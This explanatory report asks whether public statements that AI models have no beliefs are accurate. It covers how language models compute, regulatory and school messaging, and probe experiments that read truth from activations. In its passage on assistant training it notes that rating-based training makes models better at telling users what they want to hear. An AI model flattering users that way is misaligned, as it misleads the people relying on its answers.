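# Is it accurate to tell the public that AI models have no beliefs?

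## How does a language model produce an answer, and where could a belief be?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. They usually then train it further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Regulators, companies and schools often tell the public that such systems have no beliefs, or that they only predict words. The word "belief" has at least three meanings in this debate, so whether these statements are accurate depends partly on which one the speaker intends. It also depends partly on what a model computes between receiving a question and answering it.

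### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly words, but *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example of a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The program repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

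Inside the network, each token starts as a list of numbers, which passes through a long series of stages called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "New Orleans is in" the numbers for "Orleans" take in information from "New". Then a small neural network transforms the numbers for each token separately. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, differ from text to text, while the weights, which are the numbers used to compute them, stay fixed once training ends. The model predicts the next token from only the last layer's numbers for the last token, so any information used in the prediction must reach that position by then.

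Pretraining sets the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Developers give the network the start of a passage, let it predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They repeat this over a very large amount of text. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires literary history. Jurafsky and Martin argue that models pick up both from prediction. Models pick up prejudices the same way, for instance if "he" keeps following "The professor said that" in the training text.

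A model that has only been pretrained converses poorly, because it continues texts and has not been trained to reply to people. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this by giving two versions of the small model Ministral-3-8B the same message, from someone who is overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The pretrained version continues the message as a text. The other version has also gone through assistant training, in which developers train a model on many instructions paired with good responses, and have people rate its answers so that further training can favour the kind they rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this also makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear". This matters for the question of belief because an answer may reflect what raters liked as well as whatever the model represents about the facts.

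### What "it predicts the next word" leaves open

The phrase is correct about the training task and about the form of the output. It does not describe the computation in between.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" can lead people to see language models as more human than they are, and held that a bare model does not really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein think this last inference is a mistake because a system's goal does not settle how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A network trained to predict text might track truth for a similar reason. This argument establishes only that a model could track truth, and finding out whether a given model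 does requires examining it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found that the model reached this answer partly through an intermediate step, a pattern of activations for Texas, and partly through a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". More surprisingly, when the model wrote rhyming couplets, its activations carried candidate words for the end of the second line, such as "rabbit" and "habit", before it had produced that line's first word. Altering those activations changed the line the model wrote.

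So a model outputs one token at a time, but its computation can reach further ahead. It is less clear how often this happens. The team found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 openly available models, so the effect is not limited to one company's model. Results collected in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggest that the plan forms at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but at the last word before it in most open models.

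### One statement, from text to "true"

Suppose a model is given the text "Riga is the capital of Latvia. This statement is:" and has to supply the next token. No single experiment covers every step for this sentence, but research on similar sentences gives a reasonably good idea of what happens.

The text is first split into tokens, and each token becomes a list of numbers. At this point the numbers for "Riga" represent little more than which word it is. The following layers add associated information from the model's weights. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the activations to sliders, each set higher the more strongly some property is present. In his simplified example, "Michael" and "Jordan" together push up a slider for the basketball player, which, through the stored weights, pushes up others such as "plays basketball". For "Riga" the same mechanism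 would push up something like "capital of Latvia". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies a single attention component that can work in the opposite direction, turning the name of a country into the name of its capital.

Next the model has to compare what the statement asserts with what it has recalled. It cannot do so early, since "Riga is the capital of" is neither true nor false until the last word arrives. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found where the comparison probably ends up. They gave the model LLaMA-2-13B two solved examples followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for TRUE or FALSE. Then they ran the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from this second run into the first, one position and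 one layer at a time. Copying made a marked difference in three places:

- over the name of the city, where the activations probably represent which city it is;
- over the end of the statement, including the full stop;
- over the last token of the whole text, where the prediction takes shape.

Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that the activations at the end of a statement store whether the statement is true. In the Riga sentence, these would be the activations over "Latvia" and the full stop after it.

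Finally, the last layer turns the activations at the last token into probabilities for the next token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "TRUE" gets 0.90, "FALSE" gets 0.05 and all other tokens share the rest. Counting only the two verdicts, the probability of "TRUE" is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. Researchers often make the question multiple choice; the template in *Truth in Contrast* (2026) offers "(A) True (B) False". The resulting probability also depends on the wording of the question, so it doesn't measure an inner state alone. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that models given multiple-choice questions tend to overuse one of the options.

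The probability of the next word is different from the probability that the completed sentence is true. "Latvia" is a likely word after "Riga is the capital of", but that could be only because the two names often appear together in text. Marks and Tegmark found that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B makes "France" the most probable country, which would make the sentence false. Among their plain statements about cities, true sentences tended to be more probable (a correlation of 0.85), but among the versions with "not", true sentences tended to be less probable (−0.63). A state that tracks truth would have to distinguish true sentences from false ones in both sets.

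A belief about Riga could therefore be in the weights or in the activations. Beckmann suggests that the weights could hold standing beliefs, the kind a person has about Riga while thinking of something else, and that the activations could hold active beliefs, present while the model processes a text about Riga. He leaves the idea for later work and notes that the associations in the weights can be wrong. Such errors don't rule out calling the associations beliefs, since people have false beliefs too.

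### Three things people mean by "belief"

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) applies it to anything a person takes to be true, even that they have a head. People hold most of these beliefs without reflecting on them.

In the representational sense, a belief is an internal state that tracks whether something is true and guides what the system does. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then mentions it to a daughter during a video about molluscs. Something stored in Kai's memory caused the remark. The counterpart in a model would be activations at the end of the Riga sentence that differ according to whether the sentence is true, and that the model uses to produce its verdict. A pattern that correlates with truth but isn't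 used in later computation would not qualify.

Under belief as interpretation, a system believes something if supposing that it does predicts its behaviour well. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer. We can tell that he believes tax returns are normally due on April 15 without examining the inside of his head. In this sense, a model would believe that Riga is the capital of Latvia if it answered the quiz question with "Riga", planned a trip to "the Latvian capital" with a flight to Riga, and corrected a user who wrote "Tallinn". Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this idea on uncertain questions, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or which player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. They asked a model 16 differently framed questions about each case, inferred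 a single degree of belief from some of the answers, and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

Conscious conviction is a belief that someone feels, like the certainty of a witness who can still picture the red car. Many people take "belief" to mean this. A few philosophers consider such experience a mark of full belief, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *AI Wellbeing* that most theories of belief do not require it.

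A system could have a belief in either of the first two senses without any conscious conviction. Copying activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run shifts the verdict towards "TRUE", and Smolin and Wilder's degree of belief predicts answers. Both would hold whether or not the model experiences anything. This happens in people too, since Kai believed the fact about snails for several days while feeling nothing about it. "AI models have no beliefs" can therefore be true if "belief" means conscious conviction and false if it means representation, even for the same model and the same sentence. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute over the word by using the term "quasi-beliefs".

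### Terms for testing models and users

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. If the activations for true and false statements separate along a line, that line is a truth direction. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test that by steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction and checking whether the output changes. The swap of Texas for California is a similar intervention.

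Researchers call a model's report about its own internal state introspection if the report is accurate because that state caused it. Many fluent self-descriptions fail this test. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

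Model calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about nine in ten of the answers it labels "90 percent sure". User calibration is how closely a person's trust in an answer matches how likely the answer is to be right. A model can be well calibrated while its user is not, because the user may ignore the model's warning that an answer is uncertain or never see it.

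### What the message tells a user

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for the capital of Latvia, reads "Riga", and remembers a teacher saying that chatbots have no beliefs. How much should the pupil trust the answer?

If the teacher meant that the chatbot has no conscious convictions, the remark has no bearing on whether its answers are reliable. A thermometer has no convictions either, but people can still learn the temperature from it. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) connects the study of chatbots with the question of how people learn from scientific instruments. If the teacher meant that nothing inside the model tracks whether a statement is true, the remark would be a reason for some caution. But experiments can check that claim, and those on cities already count against it as a blanket claim. Either way, the pupil doesn't learn how often the chatbot is right about capitals,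 or whether it does worse on medicine doses. The warning may still do some good by making pupils less swayed by a confident tone, which led students to trust wrong answers in a study that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cite. But a pupil who applies the warning equally to every answer will doubt a correct one, such as "Riga", as much as a made-up dose.

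## What do regulators, companies and schools tell the public?

Few official statements tell people outright that AI has no beliefs. An international guide for schools says that AI does not understand. New York and California require notices that tell users of companion chatbots only that they are not dealing with a human. Google comes closest to denying belief. It warns users of its Gemini chatbot not to read personal opinions or feelings into the answers. None of these statements specifies whether it is about representation, interpretation or conscious conviction, so readers have to work that out from the wording.

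### What schools teach

On 18 June 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission presented the AILit Framework, a guide for primary and secondary schools on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills people need to use AI and judge its outputs. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* names teachers, education leaders, policymakers and designers of teaching materials as the framework's intended readers, so pupils will mostly hear its message through them. Schools don't have to adopt the framework, but it will have some influence because it feeds into PISA 2029, a round of the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds that will cover media and AI literacy for the first time.

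The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is a framework of 19 competences, each with a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. One concerns how pupils talk about AI. Under the framework, pupils at the basic level should know that AI is a non-human tool that "lacks authentic context or understanding" and produces its outputs from patterns in data. In the exercise for this competence, a teacher introduces common phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands". Pupils pick out the misleading ones, explain what is wrong with them, and look for more accurate wording. Then they discuss how language shapes their idea of what AI can do.

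At the intermediate level, pupils choose a myth that is common among their classmates and make a poster, video or podcast to correct it. The two suggested myths are "AI understands like humans" and "AI is always correct". Correcting the first does not correct the second. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't understand arithmetic as a person does, but its sums are almost always right. At the advanced level, pupils explain AI systems without attributing "human traits or abilities" to them, and study how a friendly or human-like design affects trust.

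A list of knowledge statements supports the competences. One is that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, "lacks authentic human understanding and intent". The word "human" makes this claim weaker than the one beginners get at the basic level, which denies understanding without that qualification. A system could lack human understanding and still have some other kind. "Authentic" is hard to interpret, because the competence gives no way to tell authentic understanding from any other sort.

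The statement about human understanding cites two works from 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the experiments on Chicago, Texas and rhyming couplets came later still. The age of the citations would not matter if the statement followed from the meaning of "understanding", but they are weak support if it is meant as a finding about today's systems.

The OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025) made a different claim in its May 2025 draft, which said that models learn "not through authentic understanding" but by adjusting statistical weights. That description fits how pretraining works, but it doesn't address what the finished model computes when someone asks it a question. The denial in the final version is about what a model has rather than how it learns.

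In the German edition of the framework, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), a box in the introduction warns against confusing AI with people. According to the box, AI systems produce outputs that are statistically likely to reach a goal or earn a reward, without "Bewusstsein, Verständnis oder Absicht" (consciousness, understanding or intention). The framework's English competences deny emotions and intent but do not mention consciousness.

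The rest of the box explains the reason for such a strong denial. It is mostly about AI companions, which are chatbots designed for personal conversation. In a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72 percent of the US teenagers questioned had used one. Some had discussed something serious with the chatbot instead of with a person, and others had shared personal information. The box warns about emotional attachment and harmful advice. It asks parents and teachers to correct three misconceptions: that AI knows everything, that its advice suits every situation, and that it can have a real relationship.

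Saying that AI isn't conscious is relevant to the last of these ideas, since a companion that feels nothing cannot miss anyone, but it has much less to do with whether AI knows everything. The launch announcement has a similar emphasis. In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, Rowe (2026) writes that the competences reinforce the message that AI systems are not human and cannot replace human judgement, care or relationships.

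The framework teaches pupils to check AI outputs in a separate competence, on whether to accept, revise or reject them. Beginners compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has shown them. Older or more experienced pupils look up AI-generated restaurant tips for their hometown to see whether any are outdated, wrong or made up. Advanced pupils compare several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event with trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report. These exercises work equally well whether or not the system understands anything, because pupils compare the output with something outside the system.

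Universities and colleges also publish short explanations for students. The University of Calgary's *AI Literacy Explained* (7 November 2025) describes generative AI tools as making "a very, very good guess about the best words to use", and adds that even the best guesses can be wrong. This is a friendly way of saying that the tools predict words. It doesn't claim that they only predict words, or deny that they understand or believe anything. Its weak point is the word "best", which could mean the most likely words or the true ones. These can differ, as Marks and Tegmark's sentence about Paris illustrates.

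Some AI literacy materials cover what happens inside the system. Barton Community College's library handout *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* follows a model of AI literacy by Long and Magerko. Under "How Does AI Work?", it includes a competency called "Representations", about how AI systems represent knowledge. A student who learned this would be better prepared to consider whether a model has beliefs in the representational sense than one who had learned only that AI doesn't understand.

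### What chatbot operators must tell users

New York's legislators considered requiring a statement about feelings for AI companions, but the state later adopted a law without one. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), introduced on 13 March 2025, would have required operators to give users a spoken or written notice at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours after that. Its fixed text would have said that the companion "is a computer program and not a human being" and that it "is unable to feel human emotion".

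The law that New York enacted on 9 May 2025 is narrower. It drops the sentence about emotion and the description of the companion as a computer program. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), available in full on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, requires operators to tell users, in speech or in writing, that they are "not communicating with a human". Operators can choose their own words and need not give the opening notice more than once a day, but they must still give the three-hour reminder. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to 15,000 dollars a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

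Neither text explains the difference, so it doesn't show that New York's legislators came to doubt that companions lack emotions. But an operator can comply without taking a position on what its chatbot feels. The rejected sentence was also ambiguous, since "unable to feel human emotion" could mean that the companion feels nothing, or only that whatever it feels is not a human emotion.

New York requires the notice only for systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer service systems and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A pupil who asks a general assistant for help with geography might therefore never see the notice.

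California followed with SB 243, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). It also covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a "user's social needs" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). The required notice, quoted in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, tells users that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". California requires this notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human, whereas New York requires its notice regardless.

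The bill has additional requirements for children. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, operators who know that a user is a minor must tell the user that they are interacting with AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder to take a break suggests that the legislators were thinking more of long, absorbing conversations than of wrong answers. California's notice, like New York's, contains no claim about understanding, feelings or beliefs.

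Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI literacy but does not address the public or prescribe a message. From 2 February 2025, it required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this duty, and Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) compares the two versions. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" in the same group, but the Act no longer sets a level that staff should reach.

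The Act defines AI literacy in terms of informed use and awareness of opportunities, risks and harms. An employer could probably meet the duty with training that never mentions whether AI thinks or believes anything. Interface, a European think tank, proposes such a course, in which all staff would learn that AI can fabricate outputs, and people who need AI for their jobs would also learn how their particular system fails and how to verify what it produces. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, addresses a wider audience. Its *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026) introduces a recommendation to member states that aims to give "all segments of the population" a critical understanding of AI.

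Lawmakers use verbs that the classroom exercise might count as misleading. New York's law defines AI as using inputs "to perceive real and virtual environments" and turning "such perceptions" into models. Under the EU's definition, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The AILit Framework adopts that definition, and one of its knowledge statements is that machines "learn" by inferring how to generate outputs. The framework puts quotation marks around "learn" but not around "inferring", although people infer things too. It is hard to explain what these systems do without using some verbs for human thought, and a rule against all such verbs would exclude the official definitions. The exercise doesn't give pupils a reason to accept "infers" and reject "thinks", so teachers would have to supply one.

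### What companies write about their own models

Google warns in its overview of Gemini that the chatbot's responses "might incorrectly suggest it has personal opinions or feelings". The word "incorrectly" makes this a denial that Gemini has either. On Google's account, if Gemini writes that it loves jazz, the user should not take this as true.

The warning covers less than it may seem to. People usually call something an opinion when it is a matter of taste or dispute, such as which kind of music is best or whether a tax is fair. Few would call it an opinion that Riga is the capital of Latvia, although philosophers, who use the word "belief" broadly, would call it a belief. So a user can accept Google's sentence and still not know whether Gemini represents Riga as the capital, or how far to trust it on that point.

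Even for matters of taste, the answer depends on the meaning of "opinion". In the sense of conscious conviction, having an opinion about jazz would involve some felt preference. In the interpretive sense, Gemini would have an opinion if assuming that it prefers jazz predicted its answers well across many differently worded questions. Smolin and Wilder used this sort of test for uncertain facts, and a similar one could be run for preferences. Neither a company's statement nor a single answer about jazz can settle the result in advance.

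Anthropic, by contrast, titled its 2025 article on the inner workings of Claude *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Pupils who had done the exercise on "AI thinks" would probably question that title. But the experiments in the article concern activations inside the model, such as the pattern for Texas, so "thoughts" can be read as shorthand for these intermediate steps.

Google's warning and Anthropic's title therefore do not contradict each other. A model could go through an intermediate step about Texas without having a feeling or a personal opinion about the state. But people who read both may well take them as opposite answers to the same question, because neither makes clear which sense of the mental words is meant.

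### Five claims and their bearing on belief

Each statement contains up to five claims about AI: that it is not human, that it has no feelings or consciousness, that it does not understand, that it has no opinions or beliefs, and that it only predicts words. Article 4 contains none, because it prescribes no wording. The claims in the other eight statements are as follows. "Partly" means that a text attributes outputs to statistics, patterns or probabilities but does not say that the AI predicts words.

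| Statement | Not human | No feelings or consciousness | No understanding | No opinions or beliefs | Predicts words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and European Commission, draft on how models learn | – | – | yes | – | partly |
| AILit Framework, competences and knowledge statements | yes | yes | yes | – | partly |
| OECD and European Union, German introduction | yes | yes | yes | – | partly |
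| New York State Assembly, proposed notice | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| New York, enacted notice | yes | – | – | – | – |
| California, SB 243 notice | yes | – | – | – | – |
| University of Calgary | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Google, Gemini overview | – | yes | – | yes | – |

None of the eight uses the word "belief" about an AI system, and only Google's denies that the system has opinions. The three that deny that AI understands all come from versions of one framework, so they shouldn't count as three independent judgements. The two enacted notices state only that the chatbot is not human.

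The claim that a chatbot is not human has no bearing on whether it has beliefs in any of the three senses. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, is not human either, yet he has beliefs about tax returns. The notices correct the mistake of thinking that a human is replying, which is sensible, especially when the user is a lonely teenager.

A lack of consciousness would rule out conscious convictions but not beliefs in the other two senses, as Kai's snails illustrate. A system that could not feel emotion might, in principle, still have conscious convictions, since a person can be certain of a date without feeling any emotion.

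"It does not understand" is the hardest of the five to assess because people can mean different things by it. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience is making a claim about consciousness. Someone else may mean that nothing in the system keeps track of what is true, which is a claim about representation that researchers can test by changing activations. A third person may mean that the system repeats facts but cannot use them, which researchers can test through behaviour, such as by asking it to plan a trip to the Latvian capital. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

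Saying that a model predicts words doesn't explain how it computes those predictions, so it doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs. In its version of this explanation, the University of Calgary draws the useful conclusion that a good guess can be wrong. But a doctor's diagnosis or a weather forecast can also be wrong, so students still need to know how often the model's guesses are wrong, and on which subjects.

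The AILit Framework's basic level combines several of these claims in one sentence: AI is non-human, works from patterns in data, and lacks authentic understanding. The first is certain, and the second is a fair summary of how language models work. The third depends on what "authentic understanding" means, which the sentence does not define. A ten-year-old who hears all three together from a teacher has no way of knowing that some are better supported than others.

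## Can the truth of a statement be read from a model's activations?

The truth of a statement can often be read from a model's activations if the statement makes a simple factual claim, such as where a city is. Researchers have trained probes that use only a model's activations to separate true statements about cities, animals or Spanish words from false ones, in some cases almost perfectly. The probes do much worse when a statement requires counting or several steps of arithmetic, and in weaker models they can fail when a statement contains the word "not". These results are relevant to belief in the representational sense, but not to conscious conviction. They are mostly evidence about whether a model tracks truth, and much less about whether it uses what it tracks.

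### How researchers build a probe

To build a probe, researchers start with statements that people have already labelled as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took a true statement from a table and made a false one by substituting the value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

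They then ran each statement through a model and saved one layer's activations at the last token, since only that token has information from the whole statement. One of their models, OPT-6.7B, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. Each statement became a labeled list of 4,096 numbers, which the probe receives instead of the words.

The next step is to fit a classifier to these lists. A common choice is the logistic probe, given here in the form that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use:

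p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, and μ is the average list over all the training statements. The probe multiplies each number in the list by its own weight in w and adds the results to get a score. The logistic function σ turns that score into a value between 0 and 1, with a score of zero becoming 0.5. Training adjusts the weights until true statements get values near 1 and false ones near 0, and the resulting w is the truth direction.

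Marks and Tegmark use an even simpler recipe. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. Some researchers prefer it because logistic regression can tilt its direction away from another feature that happens to overlap with truth. The tilted direction sorts the training statements well but matches the model's own representation of truth less closely.

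Finally, researchers test the probe on statements outside its training data, preferably on a new topic. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five of their topics and tested on the sixth. A probe that had learned only which cities go with which countries would fail on statements about animals. Many later studies report results as an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

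A probe has thousands of numbers to draw on, so it might find a pattern unrelated to anything the model learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this by replacing the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals. When the model had its real weights, all four reached 1.0. The probes were therefore picking up something the model had acquired in training.

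### A probe in two dimensions

An example with two numbers per statement can show how a probe works and how it can go wrong. Suppose that among plain statements such as "Paris is in France", the true ones average (2, 1) and the false ones average (0, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 0), so the probe uses only the first number. The midpoint between the averages is (1, 1).

A new statement lies at (1.6, 0.3). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.6, −0.7), and the score is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × (−0.7) = 1.2. The logistic function turns this into 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

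Now add some statements with "not". Suppose that true ones, such as "Paris is not in Spain", lie at (0, 3), and false ones, such as "Paris is not in France", lie at (2, 3). The same probe gives these results:

| Statements | Position | Score | Probe's value for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Plain, false | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Negated, true | (0, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
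| Negated, false | (2, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |

The probe gets the negated statements backwards with high confidence. This may be because the first number reflects how closely two names are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the statement contains "not". In the plain statements used for training, close association and truth always go together, so the probe could not have learned to tell them apart.

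With only these two numbers, more training data would not help. Across both kinds of statement, the true ones and the false ones have the same average, (1, 2), so the difference of means is zero. No straight line separates the two groups either. Suppose the model also computes a third number, which is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. A probe trained only on plain statements would then have the direction (2, 0, 1). It would still get the negations backwards, because it gives association more weight than truth. A probe trained on both kinds of statement would have the direction (0, 0, 1) and would be right every time. So when a probe fails on a new kind of statement, the model may still represent truth, and the probe may have found a direction that mixes truth with something else.

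### Finding truth without labels

People can label only what they already know, which limits the statements available for training. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true.

For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one version answered "Yes" (x⁺) and one answered "No" (x⁻), and saved the activations for both. They subtracted the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe could not simply detect which word came last. Then they trained a probe p to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

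loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards it for making one of the two probabilities small. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The example with three numbers shows why this might work. "Paris is in France" lies at (2, 1, 1) and "Paris is not in France" at (2, 3, 0). Subtracting the average for each kind of statement leaves (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5). Only the third number, truth, now differs between the two, so a probe must use it to give them opposite answers. A probe that relied on the first number would give a statement and its opposite the same probability, which the first term of the loss would penalize.

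The loss does not determine which of the two answers counts as "true". Burns and colleagues scored the results under both possible labelings and kept the better score, so their method's accuracy cannot fall below 50 percent.

### Early results and the trouble with "not"

The first results were promising. On topics they had not been trained on, Azaria and Mitchell's probes were right 71 percent of the time on average for OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. OPT-6.7B itself was right about 54 percent of the time when it was shown a few solved examples and asked whether each statement was true. The same kind of classifier, trained on activations from an older language model called BERT, was also right only 54 percent of the time, so the wording of the statements alone could not explain the probes' accuracy.

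Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The method did worst on GPT-J, at about 62 percent, which is a weakness because GPT-J was the only model in the study built like those behind today's chatbots.

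Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on LLaMA-30B and tested them by inserting "not" into statements such as "The earth orbits the sun". Probes in the style of Azaria and Mitchell correctly classified about 81 to 83 percent of plain scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent of the negated ones. This was below chance because the probes tended to get the negations backwards, like the probe in the table. Adding the plain versions of these facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 percent.

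Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 percent, even though the probes reached a very small loss. In the last layer, a probe gave plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones an average of 0.04, whether or not they were true. It had learned to detect the word "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the general problem that, after the method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a statement, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

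Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner datasets and larger models. They found that probes generalized better when trained on statements together with their opposites. In LLaMA-2-7B, comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" grouped by superficial features, for instance whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-weight version, true and false comparisons separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" did so in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-weight version, they separated in the same direction. In both larger models, probes trained only on these number comparisons could classify statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common apart from being true or false, so this is some of the best evidence for a general representation of truth.

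### What newer and larger models add

Bao and colleagues argue that the negation failures came mostly from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics for LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics for the LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models.

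The standard for success was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted, but the trend is still hard to explain if the probes were at fault. Azaria and Mitchell got their best early result, 83 percent, from LLaMA-2-7B, the same model whose probes failed on every topic here. A probe can generalize from statements about cities to statements about animals and still fail to generalize from affirmative statements to negated ones.

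In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to exam and trivia questions. They then used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions, 55 percent of which were correct. The probe accepted about 80 percent of the answers, and 64 percent of those were correct, which implies that only about one in five of the rejected answers was correct. The filter therefore helps, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

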